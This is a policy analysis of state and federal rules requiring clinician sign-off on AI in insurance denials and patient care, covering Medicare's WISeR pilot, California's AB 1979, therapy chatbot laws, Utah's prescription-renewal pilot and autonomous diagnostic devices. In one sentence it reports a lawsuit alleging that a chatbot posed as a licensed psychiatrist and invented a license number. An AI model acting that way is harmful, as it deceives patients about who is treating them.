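A doctor can request prior authorization or skip it, according to *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal decision by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. If the doctor requests it, the company gives a provisional yes or no, and Medicare generally pays or denies the later claim accordingly. If the doctor skips it, the company reviews the records after the procedure and before Medicare pays, so the doctor may not be paid for the work. Patients and doctors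 can appeal either kind of denial through Medicare's usual process.

CMS pays each company a share of the spending it averts and nothing for an approval. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used* puts the share at up to 25 percent. It reports that CMS's actuary warned that the companies would have "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible". At the 2024 average, one refused skin substitute could have earned a company as much as $5,300, though Medicare has since changed what it pays for them.

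*AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*, a November 2026 Newsweek article by Hanson, describes two safeguards. A company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal, and CMS cuts the pay of companies that score poorly on quality. The appeal penalty only takes back the fee, which leaves the company about where an approval would have left it, so a doubtful denial still pays better on average than a doubtful approval. Nebraska forbids private insurers to pay review companies by the number of denials, and this payment arrangement would be hard to reconcile with that law.

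WISeR's rules require a licensed clinician to review every denial, as most of the state laws require of private insurers. But TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports critics' argument that clinicians with heavy workloads often defer to the AI. The experiments on automation bias make that plausible, but nobody has published how long WISeR's clinicians spend on a file or how often they overrule the software. Arizona, Texas and Washington restrict automated denials by private insurers but cannot apply those rules to WISeR.

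### Delays, denials and a fall in treatment

The best evidence on the program's first months comes from a lawsuit that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, filed against CMS in March 2026 to get documents about the program. The foundation published about 1,000 pages in September. Cohen (2026), writing for the foundation in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, found widespread delays and denials, "operational chaos" and reports of patient harm.

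Hanson describes a second batch, released in October, which contained letters in which CMS confronted four of the six companies. New Jersey's contractor, Genzeon, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter in early February, some for 23 days, though its agreement allowed three. Arizona's contractor, Zyter, had sent no decision letters by late February. CMS told Virtix Health, the Washington contractor, that some of its letters were blank or incomplete and that it had "denial patterns that raise questions". In Ohio, Innovaccer missed an extended deadline to open its online portal, and CMS threatened to withhold payments. Genzeon took "full responsibility" and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed a rushed start and said the clinical reviews were unaffected.

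These letters are mostly about missing paperwork and slow answers, so they provide little evidence about the quality of the reviews. HEALTH CARE un-covered says the released records show thousands of inappropriate denials, while Hanson says the letters don't establish that anyone lost necessary care. Both could be right, because the foundation has released other records besides the letters.

Patients have described the delays. Bill Curry, a 65-year-old Oklahoma rancher, drives two and a half hours each way for spinal injections that treat his back pain. In February his clinic told him he now needed approval, so he had to go home and come back a month or so later, Tahir reports. The clinic then asked him to make a third visit to fill out a form, and he hasn't gone. In Washington, Michael Edgerly, a veteran who was unable to walk, waited three weeks for a denial and another four for an approval,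 according to HEALTH CARE un-covered. The state's hospital association surveyed 16 hospitals in April and found that procedures that used to take about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks just to get approval.

Neprash and Barnett measured the program's effect on treatment in an October research letter in *JAMA*, which HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) summarizes. They compared changes in the six states with changes elsewhere between a 2024–2025 baseline and the first half of 2026. Epidural steroid injections fell by 15.0 percent and the other targeted services by 19.5 percent, relative to the baseline. The program probably caused the drop, since services that didn't need approval showed no significant change.

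Neprash said the study can't show "whether the care not received was wasteful or necessary". Some of the missing care may only have been delayed. If every injection had happened four weeks later, the six-month count would have fallen by about 15 percent without any patient losing treatment. A full year of data would help to separate delay from denial, because a one-time delay of four weeks would lower a year's total by only about 8 percent. Someone would still have to read a random sample of the files to find out whether the denials were right.

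### The audit office's ruling and the votes in Congress

Four Democratic senators asked GAO in December 2025 whether CMS should have sent the WISeR notice to Congress before it took effect, according to the Senate Finance Committee (2026). The health department argued that the notice was only guidance. GAO decided on May 12, 2026, that it was a rule the department had to submit, because the new process could change the outcome of claims and so affect the rights of patients and doctors.

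The ruling did not stop the program, but it let opponents use the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress quickly repeal an agency's rule by majority vote. On July 16 the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up the repeal (U.S. Senate, *Roll Call Vote 119th Congress*, 2026). Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, told colleagues that a "shadowy, AI-driven third party" was slowing or halting care that doctors had recommended. Senator Mike Crapo, an Idaho Republican, replied that Medicare rewards doctors for the volume of services and that WISeR could reduce waste, Healthcare Dive reported. Both points hold up fairly well. Medicare does pay for a good deal of low-value care, but paying reviewers a share of the savings from care they refuse is a poor way to find it.

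The parties were less clearly divided in the House. A month earlier, the Republican-led Appropriations Committee had voted to block funding for the program, according to *House committee takes step toward blocking Medicare AI prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026). The spending bill stalled, and Congress instead passed a stopgap law that left WISeR running.

WISeR was still operating on December 5, 2026. The stopgap expires on December 11. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) expects another short extension into early 2027, and it thinks the health department's own spending bill will be among the last to pass, if it passes at all. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, but a repeal would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Opponents would probably have a better chance if they attached a funding ban to a spending bill that the president wants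 to sign. If they fail, the program can run through 2031, and CMS has said it may add more companies, regions and services.

### The insurers' pledge

Dozens of insurers signed a six-part pledge on prior authorization, which the Trump administration announced in June 2025. The pledge included a promise to have medical professionals review clinical denials. In principle, a pledge can cover patients whom a state statute can't, because the same insurers administer self-funded plans and sell Medicare Advantage.

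*Insurers Hedge on Trump-Backed Pledge To Improve Denials Process* (Sausser and Rayasam, 2026) reports that a year later some insurers would not sign an update to the pledge, and some said they would not carry out everything in the original. AHIP, the industry's trade group, says its members have eliminated 6.5 million prior authorizations, an 11 percent cut, which implies about 59 million before the pledge. Fewer requests help clinics, but the figure does not show who reviewed the remaining denials. Representative Greg Murphy, a North Carolina Republican and physician who took part in the original announcement, now says the pledge has "no teeth". An employer or state agency that wants the promise kept would have to put it in a contract.

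### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

Patients with state-regulated insurance could lose their protection if the federal government overrides state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

President Trump then signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, on December 11, 2025. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws, and the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" ones within 90 days. States with laws on that list would lose some federal broadband money. The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* argues that an executive order cannot preempt state law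 in this way. The order relies on lawsuits, grant conditions and a request for legislation, which suggests that its drafters knew this. The program also worried that states would weaken their review laws out of fear, but legislators kept passing such laws in 2026. As of summer 2026, the Commerce Department had not published its list, according to Manatt Health.

Under the order, the list must at least include laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" or that compel developers or deployers to disclose information in ways that violate the Constitution. A physician-review rule does neither, because the software can still recommend a denial and the law governs only what the insurer does next. The disclosure clauses in states such as Nebraska and Utah are more open to challenge, because an insurer that uses a tool is a deployer. But insurers must already disclose a great deal about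 their denials, so such a challenge would be difficult.

The Federal Trade Commission is considering a similar theory. In July it asked for comments on a proposed statement that a law like Colorado's AI Act is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal scheme, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). States defending a review law could also cite the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, which generally shields state insurance laws from federal statutes that don't specifically concern insurance.

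By the summer, the Justice Department had acted against only one state, Colorado, over a 2024 law meant to prevent AI systems from discriminating in important decisions (SB 24-205), not over the state's rule on denials. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on April 9, 2026. The Justice Department joined on April 24, arguing that the law made developers take race and sex into account and so violated the Equal Protection Clause. Three days later, a federal court halted enforcement while the case went on. Governor Jared Polis signed a much narrower replacement on May 14.

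The replacement largely exempts health insurers and other organizations covered by HIPAA, the federal medical privacy law. The National Health Law Program had counted on the 2024 version to cover utilization review and give patients a right to appeal AI decisions. Coloradans with state-regulated insurance will now depend mainly on the separate review law, HB 26-1139, which takes effect in January and was not part of the lawsuit.

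**Bills on development and use.** The leading bills in Congress distinguish between companies that develop AI and those that use it. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which concerns catastrophic risks from models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It would bar states from adding to developers' duties on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, but states could still regulate those who deploy or use AI, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

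An insurer that runs a denial tool is a deployer or a user, so neither the FRONTIER Act nor the June draft should affect a rule about who signs the denial. An insurer that builds its own tool, as a UnitedHealth subsidiary did with nH Predict, is a harder case. The FRONTIER Act would still make no difference, because insurers' forecasting tools are far below its threshold. Under the June draft, the insurer might argue that a rule on how the tool must work, such as California's requirement that it draw on the patient's own clinical history, regulates development.

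In November, Trahan proposed changing the FRONTIER Act so that state laws more protective than the federal one would remain in force. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) covers a December 1 conference where the argument continued. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, said that differing state rules burden companies that operate nationwide, especially smaller ones. That complaint is weaker for health insurers, which have always had to follow different rules in each state.

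A state that still worries about a federal override could copy Arizona's act. The act never mentions AI, so a federal ban on state AI laws would override little of it. Careful wording can't exempt a state law from ERISA, though, so workers in self-funded plans would need a federal rule.

Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, has proposed a framework that might lead to a federal law. It calls for "meaningful human oversight" of AI in health care decisions, lists WISeR as a concern, and would let people challenge a decision before a qualified human reviewer, according to Crowell & Moring's *Proposed AI Governance Framework* (2026). The framework is still an outline, and a bill based on it would need to define "meaningful".

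## Requiring clinician sign-off on diagnosis and treatment

Suppose the patient with the weak foot finally gets the back scan. The hospital's software may mark a damaged disc on the images, suggest a diagnosis, propose a drug for the pain and draft the discharge instructions. The coverage laws don't apply to any of this, because the hospital is giving care, not deciding whether to pay for it.

Those laws are also a poor model for regulating treatment. They can let software approve requests on its own because the patient's doctor has already judged that the patient needs the care. When software recommends a drug, no clinician may have made that judgment, and wrongly approving the drug can hurt the patient as badly as wrongly denying it. A sign-off rule for treatment would also cover many more decisions. In 2023, 65 percent of US hospitals used predictive models, according to a survey cited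 in the Assembly Committee on Health's *AB 1979* (2026), an analysis for California legislators. A single patient's stay can produce several alerts and suggestions a day.

### From a ban to "reasonable steps"

California has tried hardest to write a general rule. Assemblymember Mia Bonta introduced AB 1979 in February 2026 as a placeholder that made a trivial change to a privacy law. The substantive version, sponsored by the California Nurses Association, a union, appeared in March. CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026) reproduces the official summary of each version.

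The March version would have barred hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices from using AI "for any activity requiring the use of professional judgment". It listed assessing a patient, teaching patients and families about the illness, handing a patient over to another clinician, and writing notes that apply professional expertise. The ban would have applied even if a clinician had checked and signed off on the output.

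On April 9 Bonta narrowed the ban to AI that would "replace" professional judgment. A coalition of physicians, hospitals and health plans said this was still so vague that it amounted to banning AI in health care. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1979* (2026) proposed swapping the ban for two duties, and the April 23 version adopted them. A hospital would have to ensure that no clinical decision was "based solely" on the output of a clinical decision support system, and that a licensed professional "exercises independent professional judgment" when reviewing and approving a decision based on that output. In effect, this combined Nebraska's sole-basis rule for insurers with the independent judgment that Arizona and Utah require, and applied both to treatment. The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 15 on May 21.

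The Senate then weakened it in two steps. On June 17 it changed "exercises" to "retains the ability to exercise". On July 2 it removed the sole-basis duty and the reference to reviewing and approving decisions, and required hospitals only to take "reasonable steps". California's Board of Behavioral Sciences, which licenses therapists and had supported the April version, called these amendments "moderately significant" in its *Bill Analysis* (2026). That seems an understatement, since a doctor can retain an ability without using it.

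One clause did get stronger. The April version only barred hospitals and clinics from using AI to direct unlicensed staff in clinical functions that the law reserves for licensed people. By July the bill barred them from letting AI "independently perform" any of those functions.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1979 on September 30, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

### The hospitals' objections and the nurses' case

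The hospitals had a strong case against the March version of the bill. *AB 1979 (Bonta)* (2026), the California Hospital Association's letter to Bonta, listed tools that the bill would have outlawed, including early alerts for sepsis, draft discharge instructions, summaries for nurses changing shifts, and draft clinical notes. The California Medical Association added that the ban would apply even when a physician directly supervised the tool. A nurse who corrects a draft summary before handing over a patient is still using professional judgment, but the bill made no allowance for that.

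The hospitals' later objections were more mixed. *Vote NO on AB 1979* (Farouk, 2026), written for the same association before the Assembly vote, argued that the April version defined a clinical decision so broadly that almost any use of software might qualify. Farouk also called the duty to "ensure" independent judgment unenforceable, because it made the hospital responsible for something only the individual clinician can do. The third objection concerned a state framework that requires hospitals to share patient data. The software that sorts this data for clinicians would usually count as clinical decision support, so hospitals would have had to prove that clinicians weren't relying solely on it.

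The objection to "ensure" is partly right, because a hospital can't make a doctor think. But it does decide how many patients the doctor sees, what the screen shows first, and whether anyone gets into trouble for disagreeing with the software. The legislature could have answered the objection by requiring reasonable steps to ensure that the clinician *exercises* judgment. Instead, it softened both "ensure" and "exercises." The California Hospital Association ended up neutral on the bill, according to its *AB 1979 (Bonta, D-Alameda)* (2026).

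The nurses' union objects to sign-off itself. According to the Assembly Health Committee's analysis, the union rejects "human-in-the-loop" arrangements, in which AI makes the real clinical decision and the clinician only supervises or signs. It wants a "human in command", meaning that the licensed person makes the decision. The California Nurses Association's *A.B. 1979* (2026) argues that no board can discipline software because software holds no license. It also cites a company that promoted AI agents as replacements for nurses at $9 an hour.

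The union also argues that checking takes more time than employers admit. It says that clinicians in San Diego who used AI to draft messages to patients spent 22 percent more time looking for mistakes, and that nurses report similar trouble with AI-written handoff reports. If a hospital cuts staff because software does the drafting, the remaining nurses have more to check and less time for each patient.

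This view has some independent support. The Assembly Committee on Health pointed out that finding mistakes in a draft is a different mental task from writing one. A study it cited of AI-drafted replies to cancer patients suggested that doctors may adopt the software's clinical assessment when they think they are only borrowing its wording, and a signature would not show whether this had happened.

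But the nurses' argument doesn't justify a ban on every tool. An accurate sepsis alert warns a nurse earlier, and the nurse still decides what to do. Both sides also have money at stake, since the union represents people whose jobs the software might replace and the hospitals pay their wages.

When it passed, National Nurses United told members in *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills* that the bill "ensures that health care entities cannot use A.I. to replace the clinical judgment" of licensed professionals. That describes the April 9 version better than the final one. Bonta was more careful in the same press release, promising that professionals would "retain the ability to exercise professional judgment".

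### Fifty approvals in ten seconds

A hypothetical example shows the effect of the changes in wording. A clinic's software reads the records of patients with high blood pressure overnight and recommends new doses for fifty of them. In the morning a doctor selects all fifty and clicks "approve" without opening a record, much as Cigna's doctors did with PxDx denials.

| Version of AB 1979 | Main duty of the clinic | Is this arrangement lawful? |
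|---|---|---|
| March 19 | Don't use AI for work that needs professional judgment | No, and careful review wouldn't help |
| April 9 | Don't use AI to replace professional judgment | Probably not |
| April 23 | Ensure that AI isn't the sole basis for a decision and that the professional exercises independent judgment | No |
| June 17 | Ensure that AI isn't the sole basis and that the professional retains the ability to judge | Probably, since a doctor did decide |
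| July 2 and final | Take reasonable steps so that the professional retains the ability to judge; don't let AI do licensed work independently | Probably, if the doctor could have opened the records |

On this reading, the June 17 change mattered more than the loss of the sole-basis rule two weeks later. A sole-basis rule alone is as weak here as in Nebraska's law on insurers.

The signed act, which GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026) reproduces, doesn't require the doctor to open a record, spend any minimum time, write down a reason or note a disagreement. The duty falls on the clinic and concerns what the doctor can do. If the doctor had time to read the records and could reject any recommendation, the clinic has a good defense, even if the doctor never read them.

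The clinic would be in more trouble if it caused the haste, for example by allowing two minutes for fifty patients or disciplining doctors who rejected too many recommendations. A regulator could then argue that the doctor had lost the ability to judge. But the act doesn't define "reasonable steps", so a cautious clinic could write its own definition, with a limit on daily approvals, easy access to the records and a rule against punishing disagreement. The legislature also passed AB 2575, which would have protected clinicians who override software, but Newsom vetoed it.

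A patient could also cite the ban on independent AI, arguing that if nobody read the record, the software did the prescribing and the doctor only signed off. The clinic would reply that a licensed person approved every dose. The text doesn't settle this, and no court can have ruled on it, since the act isn't yet in force.

Older rules may matter more for the doctor personally. The Medical Board of California notes that physicians must meet the standard of care, meaning the skill and caution of other reasonably careful physicians, whether or not they use AI. They must also conduct an appropriate examination before prescribing, though not necessarily in person. A doctor who approves fifty doses without reading them could break both rules, especially if one patient's kidney disease makes the new dose dangerous. The board would probably hear about it only after something went wrong.

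The act places its main duty on clinics but is easier to enforce against doctors. The April version allowed civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and the July version still specified penalties for hospitals and clinics. The final version moved the section to a different state code and mentions only medical boards' jurisdiction over physicians who violate it and licensing boards' power to seek a court order against unlicensed practice. Prosecutors may still be able to sue a clinic under California's unfair competition law, which covers unlawful business practices in general.

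Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), a guide for the industry, describes the act as requiring steps to ensure that a provider "exercises" independent judgment. This reading is stricter than the act's text, but a clinic that follows it is unlikely to violate the act.

The April version covered automated decision systems, including ones built on ordinary statistics, but the final version covers only AI that aids decisions about diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care. It excludes scheduling, reminders and patient education unless the work requires a license, although patient education was among the activities the March version set out to protect. A fixed rule written by a programmer may also fall outside the final definition, for the same reasons that made Nebraska's clause on insurers uncertain.

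Newsom signed a companion law, SB 503, which uses the same definition. From January it will require developers and health care providers to look for tools that could give some patients worse care because of race, sex, age or another protected characteristic, and to take reasonable steps to reduce the risk. Providers must also monitor the tools' effects. By comparing a thousand recommendations, a clinic might find, for instance, that the software underestimates pain in older women, which a doctor can't see when approving one dose.

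### Therapy

Most of the other states' laws on AI in patient care concern mental health. Manatt Health counted 46 bills on AI in health care settings in 27 states in 2026. Six states enacted seven of them.

The Assembly Health Committee described two studies of therapy chatbots, one showing a benefit and the other a danger. Dartmouth researchers reported in 2025 that symptoms fell by an average of 51 percent among people with depression who used their chatbot, Therabot. When Stanford researchers sent therapy chatbots messages that hinted at suicide, some answered the literal question and missed the hint. The studies tested different chatbots, so they don't contradict each other, but a patient choosing an app can't easily tell whether it would help or miss signs of danger.

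Many other states have borrowed from the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which took effect in August 2025. The Act is meant to protect people from unqualified providers, "including unregulated artificial intelligence systems". A licensed professional may not use AI to make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients, or detect emotions or mental states, according to the National Law Review. AI may write treatment plans, but only with "review and approval by the licensed professional". That approval does not make the other uses lawful. The state can impose fines of up to $10,000.

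| State | In force since | May AI talk with clients as part of therapy? | Treatment plans that AI drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | August 1, 2025 | No | Professional must review and approve |
| Vermont | June 17, 2026 | Yes, under a professional who reviews and approves the service | Professional must review and approve |
| Maine | July 29, 2026 | No | Professional must review |
| Colorado | August 12, 2026 | Only while the professional takes part in real time | Professional must review and approve |

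Colorado's exception is unusual. The Colorado General Assembly's *Psychotherapy Artificial Intelligence Restrictions* (2026) summarizes a rule under which AI may communicate with a client if there is "synchronous, real-time interaction" among the client, the system and the professional. A therapist who is present can correct the software before the client acts on what it wrote. This is much closer supervision than a signature the next morning, but it saves almost none of the therapist's time. Colorado also enforces the principle through its 2026 law on insurers, which bars them from paying for psychotherapy that an AI system performs.

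Vermont was more permissive, allowing mental health professionals to use tools that comply with federal privacy law, including software that counts as a medical device, if the professionals stay within their scope of practice and approve the services. A company may not offer mental health services to the public without a professional, but there is an exception for approved research (DHInsights, 2026). Without that exception, it would be hard to test in Vermont whether a chatbot is safe enough to work alone.

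California's legislature also passed a therapy bill, SB 903. It would have required professionals to approve AI-generated diagnoses and treatment plans, and barred chatbots from conducting therapy without clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Governor Newsom vetoed it, saying that its broad definitions would harm legitimate clinical tools.

Older licensing laws may already apply to some chatbots. In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued the company behind Character.AI under the state's Medical Practice Act, alleging that one of its chatbots had posed as a licensed psychiatrist and invented a license number. No court had ruled on the claim by the summer, according to Manatt.

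### Reviewing the record

Texas's S.B. 1188, a 2025 law separate from the state's law on insurers, lets health care practitioners use AI to suggest a diagnosis or a course of treatment. They must tell patients they are using it and review every record it helped create, following the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. Requiring this review is sensible because an error in a chart can mislead every clinician who reads it later. But a doctor could carefully correct an AI-written note and still accept its diagnosis without questioning it.

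A newer Texas rule for behavior analysts, who treat conditions such as autism, is more precise about what review requires. Manatt reports that license holders must personally review all treatment materials that AI generated or helped produce, verify that the information is accurate and evidence-based, and document the verification in the client's file. AI may not be the sole basis for an assessment or treatment design.

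If the AI suggests restraint or punishment, the analyst must also consider whether something less intrusive would work, weigh the benefits against the harm and write down the reasons. This is one of the few rules that specify which questions the reviewer must answer. It requires the most thorough review where a mistake would do the most harm, which is more useful than requiring the same signature for every decision. An analyst can still paste in a stock justification, but a supervisor who reads ten files in a row would notice.

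### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing a way to remove the clinician gradually. The state can sign an agreement that gives a company temporary relief from particular laws while officials watch the results. In January 2026 it signed one with Doctronic, whose software decides whether to renew patients' prescriptions. Manatt describes the test as having three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What licensed physicians review |
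|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterward |
| 3 | Everyone later | A monthly sample of 5 to 10 percent |

The plan's third phase also calls for a quarterly analysis of the cases the software escalated and a yearly review of clinical outcomes.

Prescription renewals are a sensible place to start because a clinician has already chosen the drug. The usual risk is that something has changed since then, such as a pregnancy, a new drug that interacts with the old one, or an overdue blood test.

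The first two phases include too few renewals to judge rare errors well. If one renewal in every thousand would seriously harm a patient, the first 250 would have about a 22 percent chance of including at least one such case, and the full 1,250 would have about a 71 percent chance. Even if physicians found no dangerous renewals among the 1,250, the true rate could plausibly be as high as one in 400. That rate could be acceptable for a common drug with a wide margin of safety, but probably not for a blood thinner.

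Sampling in the third phase can show whether the software is getting worse overall, but it would miss most individual mistakes. If the software handles 10,000 renewals a month and ten of them are dangerous, a 5 percent sample would include at least one of the ten in about 40 percent of months, and a 10 percent sample in about 65 percent. By the time a reviewer finds a mistake, the patient may have been taking the drug for weeks. A better design would sample more heavily from risky drugs and from patients with recent changes in their records, and include planted errors to test the reviewing physicians.

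The Utah Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the pilot on April 20, 2026. It said nobody had consulted it before the launch and that overseeing refills is "a task reserved for properly licensed medical practitioners". State officials refused the next day. They pointed out that the pilot was still in phase 1, with a physician checking every renewal, and promised to consult the board on future health care agreements. The reply was accurate, but it did not address the two later phases, to which the board's objection mainly applies. In May, Public Citizen also called for a suspension. Manatt's summer newsletter reports no suspension and no move to phase 2.

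By then Utah had signed one more such agreement in health care, with an AI psychiatry company in March. Bills in Idaho and Iowa, based on a model from the Cicero Institute, a think tank, would have gone further and licensed the software itself, with tiers for different degrees of autonomy and a state board to supervise it. A company would have started with a two-year provisional license. Neither bill passed before the legislatures adjourned. Such a system would partly answer the nurses' complaint that no board can discipline software, because the state could suspend the product everywhere at once. It couldn't do much about a hospital that had installed a good product badly.

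### Doses within a doctor's limits

A clinician can approve the limits within which software decides, instead of approving each decision. In late June 2026, UpDoc announced that the FDA had cleared a product that talks with patients between appointments and adjusts their medication doses within limits that each patient's clinician sets. Manatt describes this as the first clearance for medical software that uses a large language model to deal directly with patients.

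Suppose a doctor treating diabetes allows between 10 and 40 units of insulin a day, with changes of no more than 2 units every three days. The software can then adjust the dose twice a week based on the patient's blood sugar readings, without the doctor approving each change. A mistake can make the dose wrong by at most 2 units before the next set of readings, and the dose can never go above 40.

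Limits don't catch every error. A patient with a stomach bug who has stopped eating might need much less insulin than usual, and a dose well within the limits could be dangerous for a few days. The doctor has to predict such situations and tell the software when to stop and call them. Tighter limits are safer but produce more calls, and a doctor who gets too many may start approving doses without thinking.

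The economics favor such arrangements. In July 2026 Medicare began a ten-year test called ACCESS, which pays organizations to manage chronic conditions. Manatt puts the payment at no more than $180 to $360 per patient per year and expects participants to rely heavily on automation. At $150 an hour, $360 buys 144 minutes of a physician's time, with nothing left for software or staff. A three-minute check every week would take 156 minutes. A program that pays this little can't support a careful weekly sign-off by a physician, whatever a statute requires. A nurse's time would cost less, but the budget would still be tight.

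### Tests that no clinician reads

The FDA has also authorized devices that make a diagnostic decision without a clinician interpreting the result. The first, in April 2018, was IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can blind people with diabetes. A staff member in an ordinary clinic photographs both eyes, and the software recommends either a visit to an eye specialist or another test in 12 months. Eyenuk's EyeArt followed in 2020 and AEYE Health's AEYE-DS in 2022. Most other AI devices the agency has authorized only assist a clinician, who still reads the image.

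The FDA based its first decision on a study of 900 patients at ten primary care sites. The software correctly identified 87.4 percent of the patients with more than mild disease and 89.5 percent of those without it. At those rates, if a clinic tested 1,000 people with diabetes, 200 of whom had more than mild disease, the software would find about 175 of them and miss 25. It would also refer about 84 of the other 800 to a specialist unnecessarily.

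In this design a human checks only the positive results. The specialist will correct the 84 false alarms, but nobody looks again at the 25 missed patients until their next test. A coverage rule requires human review where the worst errors occur, and this design seems to do the opposite.

The defense is that many people with diabetes skip their yearly visit to a specialist, so the realistic alternative is often no eye test. Requiring an eye doctor to read every photograph would find some of the 25, but it would also bring back the shortage the device was designed to get around. The argument works best for a narrow test with a known error rate, where the patient will have another test in a year. It would be much weaker for software that diagnoses chest pain.

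California's new act, AB 1979, may complicate the use of these devices because it bars clinics from letting AI independently perform licensed functions. The Medical Board says that AI may not practice medicine, which includes diagnosing and treating patients. A clinic could answer that an autonomous eye test is like a laboratory test that a doctor orders and then acts on. UpDoc's customers could argue that the limits a doctor sets are the prescription, and the software only carries it out. Both answers are reasonable, but the act has no exception for products that the FDA has authorized, so clinics would benefit from written guidance before January.

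### One radiologist instead of two

The best evidence for reducing human review comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to that arrangement or to screening with AI support. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for cancer risk and marked suspicious spots for the radiologists. One radiologist read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores.

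Interim results had shown that AI cut the number of readings by 44 percent. The main question was whether radiologists were missing cancers as a result. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers and colleagues, reported the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Screening with AI caught 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent for two radiologists without it, and produced no more false alarms.

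The researchers also counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings and may include tumors that the earlier screening missed. These were 12 percent less common in the AI group, a difference that could be due to chance. But the trial only needed to show that the AI group did no worse, and it showed that.

The Swedish evidence is stronger than that from the reading experiments, in which researchers planted many errors. The radiologists in Sweden worked with real patients and the software's real error rate, and researchers followed the women long enough to find cancers that both the radiologists and the software had missed. But the evidence comes from one screening program, and software that does well there may do worse on other equipment or in a different population.

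The trial also supports a form of sign-off in which software allocates clinicians' time according to risk. Its software determined how much human attention each mammogram got, and the second radiologist's time went to the women most likely to have cancer. Hospitals could do something similar with other decisions, for example by having a pharmacist recheck only the riskiest prescriptions.

At least one radiologist read every mammogram in the trial. In the United States, a single radiologist usually reads each screening mammogram. An American clinic that wanted the same 44 percent cut would therefore have to leave some mammograms with no human reader, which the trial didn't test.

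## Deciding when sign-off should be mandatory

The Swedish trial didn't test removing the last human reader. That is a bigger step than removing the second, because supporters of sign-off want it not only to catch errors but also to give the patient someone to question and the state someone to discipline. A rule that catches few errors might still be worth having for those reasons, so each argument needs a separate answer.

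### What a signature is supposed to add

Many supporters of sign-off argue from fairness. They say an insurer that refuses care owes the patient a reason from a person who is accountable for it, because even a correct denial feels arbitrary if nobody will defend it.

Opponents can answer that a signature doesn't supply a reason. A medical director signed Nick van Terheyden's PxDx letter, but at about a second per claim, the director can hardly have formed a view of his vitamin D test. This shows that a signature isn't enough, but the insurer still has a duty to give a reason for the denial. California's rule that a denial must include the responsible professional's name and direct telephone number comes closer to meeting that duty, because a doctor who calls can find out whether the reviewer had a reason. The fairness argument doesn't support requiring sign-off on approvals, since hardly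 anyone asks an insurer to justify an approval.

A clinician may also know things that the data leave out. Suppose a patient with a broken hip is about to go home, and the nurse knows that the daughter who had planned to help has moved away, but nobody has entered this in the record. The California Assembly's *Assembly Third Reading* (2026), an analysis of a bill on clinicians and AI, describes a hospital that trained models on 15,000 pneumonia patients to find out which new patients were at greatest risk. One of the most accurate models recommended treating people with asthma as outpatients. Asthma patients in the data had died less often, but only because doctors knew they were in danger and gave them more intensive care, which the model did not take into account.

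Both sides can use this example. A doctor asked to send an asthma patient home would probably refuse, so sign-off could have caught the error. But testers found it before anyone used the model, which protected every patient, while sign-off would have relied on each doctor noticing the error each time. An insurer's reviewer is also less able to catch such errors than the doctor at the bedside, because the reviewer works from the same file as the software. For insurers, the argument therefore supports requiring reviewers to call the treating clinician more than requiring them to sign.

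Supporters also expect insurers to issue denials more carefully when each one takes staff time. A fee would have the same effect. If a state charged $25 for every automated denial, it would cost the insurer in the earlier example the same $2 million as physician review and discourage the same denials of inexpensive care. The physicians could go back to treating patients, and the state could spend the money on helping people appeal. But a fee wouldn't catch any wrong denials, so the case for requiring physician review instead depends on physicians catching some. Neither method does much to discourage denials of expensive care.

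The last argument is that a medical board can suspend a doctor but not a program, so a doctor who could lose a career for signing 60,000 careless denials a month has a reason to refuse. But boards mostly learn of problems after the harm is done. Some states also protect reviewers. South Carolina, for example, generally doesn't count a physician's denial as the practice of medicine. And when one physician loses a license, the program keeps running and someone else signs the denials. The threat works best on physicians who can refuse to sign and keep their jobs, and most of the statutes do little to protect those who refuse.

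### What sign-off can get wrong

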